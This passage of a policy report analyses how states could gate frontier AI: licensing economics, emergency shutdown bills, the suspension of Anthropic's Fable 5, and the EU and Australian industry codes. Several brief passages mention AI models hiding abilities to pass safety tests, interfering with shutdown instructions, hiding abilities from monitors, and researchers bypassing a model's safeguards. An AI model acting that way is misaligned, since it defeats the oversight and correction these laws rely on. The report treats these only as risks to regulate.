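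A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national one, sets numerical limits for this assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the sampled questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. American proposals could sensibly copy the 5 percent limit, so that they restrict needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.

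The CAC reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. Another 105 applications built on models that had already passed had completed a lighter provincial registration. China's experience shows that a state can check hundreds of AI services before launch while its industry keeps growing.

It provides much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. The tests concentrate on unlawful or politically sensitive answers, which officials can check by reading them. Finding out whether a model can break into a defended network takes far longer. The Measures also exempt research and development that does not serve the public, so they do not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. The CAC publishes the names of services it approves but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it makes mistakes.

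### When a gate is worth its cost

Any approval test will hold back some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. Suppose 2 out of 100 models are dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it holds back 1.6 dangerous models (2 × 0.8), misses 0.4 and holds back 9.8 safe ones (98 × 0.1). Only about one in seven of the models it holds back is dangerous, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models are much more common.

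Review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of delay. Suppose delaying one model by a month costs society $50 million in lost benefits. Review takes two months for every model, and a wrong flag adds four more while the developer shows that its model is safe. For 100 models, the reviews cost $10 billion and the wrong flags cost $1.96 billion. The total is $11.96 billion, or about $7.5 billion per dangerous model stopped, since review stops 1.6 of them. Review is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous model would, on average, have done more than $7.5 billion in harm. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

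| Share of models that are dangerous | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models held | Break-even harm per dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.4 | 9.95 | $30 billion |
| 2 percent | 1.6 | 9.8 | $7.5 billion |
| 10 percent | 8 | 9 | $1.5 billion |
| 20 percent | 16 | 8 | $0.7 billion |

The break-even figure is an average over all dangerous models, including those nobody would have misused. In the 2 percent case, if only one dangerous model in ten led to a disaster, each disaster would have to cost $75 billion for the gate to break even. The state laws count property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. If the average harm per dangerous model were $1 billion, about 15 percent of models would have to be dangerous for the gate to break even.

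Most of the cost comes from making every model wait, so shortening the review matters more than reducing false alarms. Cutting the review to one month lowers the break-even figure from $7.5 billion to about $4.4 billion, while halving the rate of false alarms lowers it only to about $6.9 billion. An office could avoid much of the wait by testing the model while the developer was still finishing it.

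A second, independent test for flagged models would reduce the number of safe models held. If the office held only models that failed both tests, it would hold about 1 safe model instead of 9.8, but it would stop 1.3 dangerous models instead of 1.6. Two tests that share a weakness are not independent, however, and a model that hides its abilities could pass both. If hiding cut the detection rate from 80 percent to 40 percent, the break-even figure would double to about $15 billion.

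The $50 million is also easy to overstate. A developer would count every sale it lost to a rival, but society loses only the benefit that customers go without, which may be small when a rival's model serves them nearly as well.

The small number of models would make the office hard to defend politically. With 10 covered models a year and 2 percent of them dangerous, there is an 82 percent chance that no dangerous model appears in a given year. In most years the office would hold back about one safe model and stop nothing dangerous, so critics would call it useless even if it were worth having over twenty years.

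### Objections and the evidence for the replies

The most common objection to licensing is that it would cause delays. Biometric Update reports a White House warning that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the country against China. Supporters reply that the law can set deadlines for reviews, and drug regulation provides evidence for this. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review targets, and approval times fell sharply over the following decade. The FDA became faster even though drugs are not approved automatically when it misses a target.

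Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a reviewer with a week left has an obvious reason to stop asking questions. An AI office should therefore have enough staff to finish reviews well before their deadlines.

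A wait of this length would not necessarily ruin a leading developer. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose the timing itself, and a company that must wait for official approval after its rival has received it is in a worse position.

Licensing can also protect incumbents. If an application costs $20 million, that would be 0.25 percent of yearly revenue for a laboratory that earns $8 billion, but twice the yearly revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. For a start-up that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, the application would take a little over 1 percent of its budget. The wait for approval would hurt it more, because it may have nothing else to sell during the review, while the laboratory can sell last year's model. Incumbents may also gain influence over the licensor, a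 problem known as regulatory capture.

Narrow coverage would address part of this objection. A licensing law could copy the FRONTIER Act's tiers, which place heavier duties on larger developers. The error-rate example also supports narrow coverage, because requiring approval is much easier to justify when 10 percent of the covered models are dangerous than when 0.5 percent are. But the example is only a calculation, and it assumes that the coverage rules pick out the riskier models. Nobody has measured how well training compute or spending does so.

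Provisional licences address the start-up's problem more directly, by letting a new company sell to a limited number of monitored customers while the office finishes its review. They also help with the objection that approval standards go out of date, because a model must be retested under newer rules when its short licence ends. The FDA has long used a similar process, accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug on early evidence if it completes further trials. One such drug, Makena, reached the market in 2011 as a treatment to prevent premature birth. Results of a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that it did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. An AI licence should avoid this delay by expiring automatically unless the developer proves its case.

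Open models are the hardest case for licensing, and the proposed solutions rest on little evidence. Revoking a licence does not remove copies that people already have, so the law would have to require separate approval before a developer released a model's weights. The break-even calculation favours a stricter test for open models because downloaded copies can go on causing harm after the first incident, whereas a developer can withdraw a hosted model. A domestic licence would not stop a foreign company from publishing weights. The state could forbid cloud companies and other commercial hosts from offering an unapproved foreign model. This would reduce its use by ordinary customers, but a criminal group with its own chips could still run it.

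## Emergency orders and the use of powers written for other purposes

American developers don't need permission to release a frontier model, so a government that discovers a danger after release needs a separate power to restrict the model. An emergency order is a time-limited order to restrict or withdraw an otherwise lawful model. Congress has not yet created a power to issue such orders for AI, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. That law exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries.

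### What an emergency power has to settle

The trigger is the event or danger that permits an emergency order, such as a credible risk of mass casualties or an incident that has already happened. An official then makes a finding, a written conclusion that the facts meet the trigger. Notice warns the developer and may give it time to fix the problem. An end date prevents a temporary measure from becoming a permanent ban without justification. A hearing lets the developer contest the evidence within the agency, and judicial review lets it ask a court to overturn the order.

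It is hard to decide which of these steps should come before the model stops and which should come after. Invented figures show why the order to stop may have to come first. An official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a reported danger is real. If it is real, the model has a 1 percent chance each day of causing a $10 billion disaster, so each day of waiting costs $10 million in expected harm (0.1 × 0.01 × $10 billion). If society gains $50 million a month from the model, each day offline costs about $1.7 million. Stopping the model at once costs much less than waiting, even though the danger is probably not real.

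If a hearing a week later lowers the estimated chance that the danger is real to 1 percent, the expected harm falls to $1 million a day, and keeping the model offline costs more than it saves. A power to act quickly therefore needs an equally quick review.

### Three designs

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to wait. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing,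 at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

If a provisional order took effect on 1 March and a final order followed when it ran out, the model could stay offline for 135 days, until 14 July. That is a large part of the time a frontier model stays competitive.

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would allow narrower orders than a full shutdown. The Secretary could restrict particular users, uses or channels of access, or make the restriction depend on whether the developer had a specified safeguard. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger. Department staff would have to apply any risk assessment methods the department had published before the Secretary made a finding. Because this duty would not apply if no methods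 had been published, Congress should require their publication by a fixed date.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model. It would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded a copy and worked alone.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, but only after a "covered incident". The harm threshold is 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct the developer or operator did not intend, which is lower than the FRONTIER Act's. Some incidents would qualify without causing harm, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding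 an ability from a monitoring system.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the Secretary to lift one after the company has fixed the problem, which is a serious omission in an emergency power.

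Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, it is unclear whether the bill would cover a similar incident, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the hack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Congress could fix this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

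Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington before suspending a model, even if the department had decided that the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other agency could halt a model independently.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
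|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent danger on a similar scale |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | None reported |
| Developer's challenge | Hearing, then court | Petition, then court | In court, before any order |
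| Status | Bill, under revision | Bill, in committee | Privately circulated draft |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so requiring a judge's approval wouldn't necessarily be slow. The larger problem is that Commerce would have to persuade the judge while the developer held most of the records. Congress could combine the designs by letting the Secretary act alone for ten days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

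### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reported that on 10 June the company asked Congress to give the government authority to block or delay dangerous releases. On 12 June the government stopped both models, although no such law existed.

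The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's response and the log of a script that kept querying the model. Willison's access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the directive arrived.

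The order applied to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off access worldwide. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the problem extends to software other companies build on a model, whose users the developer may never see.

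The directive did not match the danger, because American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign ones. A developer that had verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the directive while continuing to serve Americans. The directive may also have kept foreign engineers at Anthropic from working on the repair.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It said the weakness was narrow and that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown. Anthropic's later tests supported this, and it reports that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

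Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the company's comparison with other models covers only what the researchers demonstrated. By Anthropic's own account, the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an official could reasonably have worried that someone would extend the method. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the decision "may or may not have been wise", depending on whom one believes about how serious the weakness was. Outsiders would have had more information for judging the decision if the government had published its reasons.

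On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Fortune (2026). The less protected model came back first because officials knew who would use it. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned the next day.

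Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also made four commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
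- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Lutnick said on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), but that term gives other developers little guidance. The commitments also go well beyond the reported weakness. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to lift an order once the developer met the order's stated conditions or the risk had passed. This would make it harder to use a shutdown as leverage for unrelated concessions.

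### The same case under the three designs

Lieu and Moran pointed to the 12 June directive when they announced their bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the bill would probably not have authorised an order in June, because its list of incidents does not clearly cover a weakness that researchers find in a safeguard.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have restricted only the hacking-related functions, for Americans and foreigners alike, and Anthropic would have received at least a preliminary written basis. The company would then have argued that the risk did not meet the bill's trigger, because the definition covers help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available" and other public models could apparently give the same help. The Secretary could have replied that the definition excludes information only if people can find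 it somewhere other than an AI model. Congress should settle whether a danger that several models share can justify stopping one of them.

The whole episode was also short enough to fit within a 45-day provisional order. Commerce could have stopped the model, negotiated and lifted the order without making the full finding, so the fast hearing matters more than the rules for final orders. Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to show its evidence to a judge before the shutdown. That might have prevented a mistaken order or left a dangerous weakness open over a weekend.

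### From the Defense Production Act to the June order

Before export control was used this way, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finalised it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a sign of a lighter approach. The reporting duty, which depended on an old statute and a president's willingness to use it, lasted less than 15 months.

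Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Public release may come later.

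The 30-day window was a compromise. Industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, secured the 30 days and a voluntary framework, while others wanted a mandatory one. He and a White House economic official also pushed for a clause that denies any power to require licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

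That clause only prevents anyone from reading the order's section on frontier models as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves the authority that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore restrict Fable 5 ten days later without breaching the order's wording, although doing so was hard to reconcile with the order's purpose.

### Is the August framework licensing in practice?

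The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It points to OpenAI, which on 26 June limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer, and the Institute for Law & AI also calls the episode de facto licensing.

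Several law firms read the June order differently. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) call it "light-touch", and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) stresses that it disclaims licensing power. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes the middle position that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a significant system for review before release. These firms analysed the June text, so their reading does not settle how officials have used the August framework.

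For 18 days, foreign access to Anthropic's two models required a license. GPT-5.6 was under no such requirement, and OpenAI could lawfully have released it, but it waited 12 days for the go-ahead. If the only risk it saw in refusing was a shutdown as long as Anthropic's, waiting made sense only if it put the chance of one above two in three (12 ÷ 18). OpenAI may have feared worse, such as losing government contracts, or it may have thought the request reasonable.

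The evidence that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to cooperate is weak. Anthropic says it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, and the think tank accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over defence contracts, which makes an unexplained order harder to trust.

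The phrase "licensing in practice" therefore overstates what is known about the framework, but it describes the position of a cautious developer fairly well. Such a developer has to guess what officials want and what they will do if it refuses. A developer that released a covered model without taking part would test more clearly whether participation is voluntary. Publishing the framework would help sooner, since critics could then check whether it contains an approval step.

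### What borrowed powers offer and lack

The main advantage of using a power written for another purpose is speed. Commerce already had the statute, the staff and the penalties, and it could act three days after Anthropic released the models. A new law might take years, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be no use against a danger that appeared before Congress passed the Act. This is a good reason to keep existing powers available until a tailored one exists.

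The problems come from using a law for a purpose its drafters did not have in mind. Export officials ask who receives a technology and where, so they tend to restrict it by nationality or destination, whereas a safety official would ask which function is dangerous and which safeguard would contain it. Developers also had no published standard for how serious a weakness must be before the government acts. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a weakness by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. Officials could adopt something similar, though the companies they regulate shouldn't have the final say on the scores.

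Court review is weaker too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the procedural and review rules that normally bind federal agencies, although a company can still raise constitutional claims. A developer in Anthropic's position has more to gain from negotiating than from suing, which gives an agency that expects this less reason to explain its decisions.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still impose an export restriction by citing ordinary national security grounds. Congress could require any order that stops most of a model's users from reaching it to meet the same standards of notice, reasons and review, whatever statute the official relied on. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar rule, with disclosure and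 court review regardless of the authority used.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Until Congress acts, a Commerce Secretary who wanted to stop another model would have to rely on the same export controls.

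## Industry codes that the state can replace with its own rules

Duties such as testing a model and protecting its weights need detailed rules that change with the technology, and companies often know the details better than officials do. Some governments therefore let the industry help write a code but keep a statutory fallback, the power to impose rules if the code is missing or inadequate. The EU takes this approach to general-purpose AI, and Australia takes it to online safety. Australia's regulator has already used its fallback power.

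The design has five steps:

1. The legislature puts general duties on every company of a certain kind.
2. Companies and other interested parties help to turn those duties into a code of specific measures, by a deadline.
3. A regulator judges whether the code covers the duties.
4. A company that signs the code can show compliance by following it, and a company that refuses has to show compliance some other way.
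5. If the code is late or inadequate, the regulator may write the rules itself.

The first step makes this design different from the White House Accord, because a company that refuses to sign an EU code still has the legal duty.

### How the EU code came about

Two articles of the AI Act set the duties, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both with this year's amendments. Article 53 contains the documentation and training-data duties described earlier and a duty to follow copyright law. Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It requires developers to test these models, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect the models from attack.

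Article 56 provides for the code. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. According to the Commission, more than 1,400 participants sent over 1,600 written submissions. AI companies could comment on the text but did not control it.

The drafters delivered the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared it adequate on 1 August. If no code had been ready, the Commission could have imposed its own rules from 2 August.

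### What the safety chapter requires

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten of the code's twelve commitments.

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each model it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It then tests the model and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, summarises the chapter as requiring signatories to base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risks are acceptable.

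The company writes those criteria, so the chapter shares a weakness with California's SB 53. The chapter limits this problem in two ways. The company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that chose an obviously outdated test would therefore break the code even if its own framework allowed it.

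Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them deep access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what evaluators may need, including the model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if others have already shown a comparable model to be safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories could use the second exception often, because few organisations can do this work. The AI Office could narrow it by publishing a list of qualified evaluators, which would make it harder for a signatory to claim that it found none.

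Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where doing so would help assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls these summaries a significant improvement on current practice, because several companies had published no framework.

Some of the wording is still hard to apply. Commitment 8 makes companies assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret this commitment, with a checklist for companies. In the meantime, a company that wanted to do the minimum could choose its own interpretation.

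### What signing changes

The Commission says that signing the code creates no new legal duties and only helps companies meet the ones they already have. But signing does change how the regulator treats a company. The Commission concentrates on whether a signatory follows the code, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that doing so may reduce a fine. The AI Office also promised that, in the first year, it would not treat a signatory as breaking the Act merely because it had not yet put every commitment in place. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

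Following the code is not a complete defence. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance. The EU's code on labelling AI-generated content has the same design, and the Commission stated in its July 2026 opinion on that code that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*.

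A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It would lose the easier treatment but keep every duty in Articles 53 and 55. Withdrawal is therefore much less serious than Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, after which the company had no outside duty to pause.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies on the original list in August 2025, but all the large ones she named are still signatories.

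xAI signed only the safety chapter. It accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The first list contained no Chinese company, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the current one.

Meta refused the whole code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported.

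Kaplan's second objection has some basis. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, and a recital to the Act allows "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. The code's measure on outside evaluators is therefore more specific than the Act. But Meta could sell its models in Europe without accepting that measure if it persuaded the AI Office that its own methods met Article 55.

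Suppose the start-up from the section on coverage, whose model is above the European threshold, declines to sign the code and tests its model with 12 of its own engineers. It would have to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. The start-up would have to explain why its engineers are as reliable as outsiders, and it could cite the recital. The AI Office could reply that outside evaluation has become the state of the art, which Article 55 requires. The Office could also ask for more information, or for access to the model to run its own tests.

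The regulator still uses the code as the point of comparison for developers that refuse to sign it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), says the office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents developers in dealings with the office, so he has seen its expectations directly. If he is right, a voluntary code has become close to a minimum standard. The US administration went further in 2025, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta's refusal to sign counts against that accusation.

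### The European fallback after the Digital Omnibus

The Commission found the code adequate, so it hasn't imposed common rules for general-purpose models. Article 56(9) would let it impose them through an implementing act, a binding regulation that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states has voted on it.

This summer's Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The reason given in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) is that codes have limited legal effect and so do not need formal approval. The Act had never explained what general validity would mean for a company that had not signed the code. The Commission can no longer try to extend a code to such companies, but it can still replace an inadequate code with its own rules.

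The Commission can use the remaining power only if a code is late or inadequate, so developers' refusal to sign does not trigger it, however many refuse. It is also unclear whether the power applies when an adequate code becomes outdated. The amended Act requires the Commission to monitor codes regularly, so it could probably declare the code inadequate later and then impose rules, but a developer might argue that the power was meant only for the original assessment. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should happen by July 2027. An amendment should state that the Commission can also impose rules if a code fails a later review.

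### Australia's rejected codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gives a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, similar powers over harmful online material. Industry associations write a code for each part of the online industry. If the Commissioner finds that a code provides "appropriate community safeguards", she registers it. The code then covers every company in that part of the industry, including those that opposed it. If she refuses to register a code, she can write a binding industry standard.

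In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for codes on the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terrorist content. On 1 June 2023 she announced that she had accepted five codes, for social media, app stores, hosting, internet access and equipment, and rejected two. One of the rejected codes covered services such as email and private messaging, and the other covered websites, apps and online file storage. She rejected them mainly because they lacked a strong enough commitment to detect known child abuse material.

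She postponed an eighth decision, on search engines. While the industry was drafting that code, Microsoft and Google began adding generative AI to search, and the draft did not cover these features. The industry rewrote the code within about three months. The version she registered in September 2023 requires search companies to stop their AI features from generating synthetic child abuse material.

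She wrote standards to replace the two rejected codes. She consulted on drafts from November 2023 and finalized them in June 2024, and the standards took effect on 22 December 2024. Technology companies and privacy groups had warned that the drafts might force services to weaken encryption, and the final text made clear that services did not have to do so.

The standard for websites and apps also covers generative AI services that carry a material risk of being used to generate the prohibited content, and platforms that distribute AI models. High-risk services must test their models regularly for this misuse and fix any problems they find. In late 2025, after the regulator raised concerns, Hugging Face, which hosts models made by others, changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk that the models they upload will produce prohibited content. A national regulator can therefore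 influence even openly available models by regulating the sites that host them. The standard is evidence that the method can work, but it does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

| | EU code for general-purpose AI | Australian online safety codes |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Independent experts, after wide consultation | Industry associations |
| Whom the code covers | Companies that sign | Every company in that part of the industry, once registered |
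| What triggers the fallback | A late or inadequate code | No code, or one the Commissioner refuses to register |
| Who imposes the rules | Commission, after a committee vote | eSafety Commissioner |
| Use so far | None | Two standards, in force since December 2024 |

### Bargaining in the shadow of the imposed rule

The code an industry offers depends on what it expects to happen if the regulator rejects it. Suppose an industry planning four years ahead can submit either an adequate code or a weak one that costs nothing. If it submits the weak code, there is an 80 percent chance that the regulator will impose a rule costing the industry $100 million a year. The rule would take one year to arrive, leaving three years of costs, so the expected cost of submitting the weak code is $240 million (0.8 × 3 × $100 million). The industry would therefore accept an adequate code that cost up to $60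 million a year over the four years.

| Yearly cost of imposed rule | Chance the regulator imposes it | Years before it applies | Most the industry would accept in a code, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 80 percent | 1 | $60 million |
| $100 million | 80 percent | 3 | $20 million |
| $100 million | 20 percent | 1 | $15 million |
| $40 million | 80 percent | 1 | $24 million |

If an adequate code would cost $30 million a year, the industry writes one only in the case shown in the first row. Delaying the state's fallback rules, making them less likely or making them milder is enough by itself to lead to a weak code.

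Threatening a harsher rule may not help, because the regulator is less likely to impose it. A regulator that would have to ban a popular product may back down or lose in court, and companies know this. A threat of $300 million a year with a 10 percent chance of use is worth less to the regulator than the one in the first row. The best default is a strict rule that officials would be willing to apply on the day the deadline passes.

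Companies also have different interests when they negotiate a code. A fixed cost, like that of a licence application, is a far greater burden for a start-up than for a large laboratory. The laboratory might therefore prefer the state's default rule because that rule would hurt smaller rivals more, and might help write a poor code so that the state imposes the default. A regulator could reduce this incentive by scaling the default to company size.

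Australia's experience fits the model in part. The search companies improved their code within months while the Commissioner delayed her decision. In 2024 she asked for a second round of codes, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children. She again said she would write standards if the drafts were too weak, and in 2025 she registered all of them, including rules for AI companion chatbots. By then the industry had seen her use that power, but it had also gained experience in drafting, and politicians were demanding more protection for children, so the threat may not be the only reason the second round succeeded.

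The first round also shows that an industry can gain time by offering a weak code. The five accepted codes took effect on 16 December 2023, but the industry sections whose codes were rejected had no comparable duties until 22 December 2024, about a year later. Almost 19 months passed between the rejection and a working standard, which is long enough for several generations of frontier AI models.

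Time pressure weakened the European Commission's threat to replace the industry code with its own rules. The Commission received the code 23 days before developers' legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025. If it had rejected the code, developers would have had neither an agreed way to show compliance nor common rules to follow, and new rules would have needed a committee vote. The code was not necessarily weak as a result. Independent experts wrote it, and it calls for more outside testing than any American state law. But the Commission could have judged the final text more freely if it had had a set of common rules ready.

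A legislature can solve the timing problem by writing the default into the law. In 1984 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates. If the agency missed a date, companies could no longer bury the affected waste on land, so waste producers had a strong reason to want the standards on time. The agency finished the last group of standards on the final deadline, in May 1990. An AI law could similarly provide that, if no adequate code exists by a given date, every covered developer must give outside testers 30 days with each model before release. Developers would have no reason to delay the code, because delay would leave them with this blunt rule.

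Under the White House Accord, no official has to judge whether the signatories' minimum internal standards are adequate, and none can replace them. The chance of an imposed rule is close to zero while Trump opposes new regulation, though the companies may fear rules from the next Congress. Congress could change this with a short law telling the Commerce Department to assess the standards and set its own if they fell short.

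### When rivals agree on safety terms

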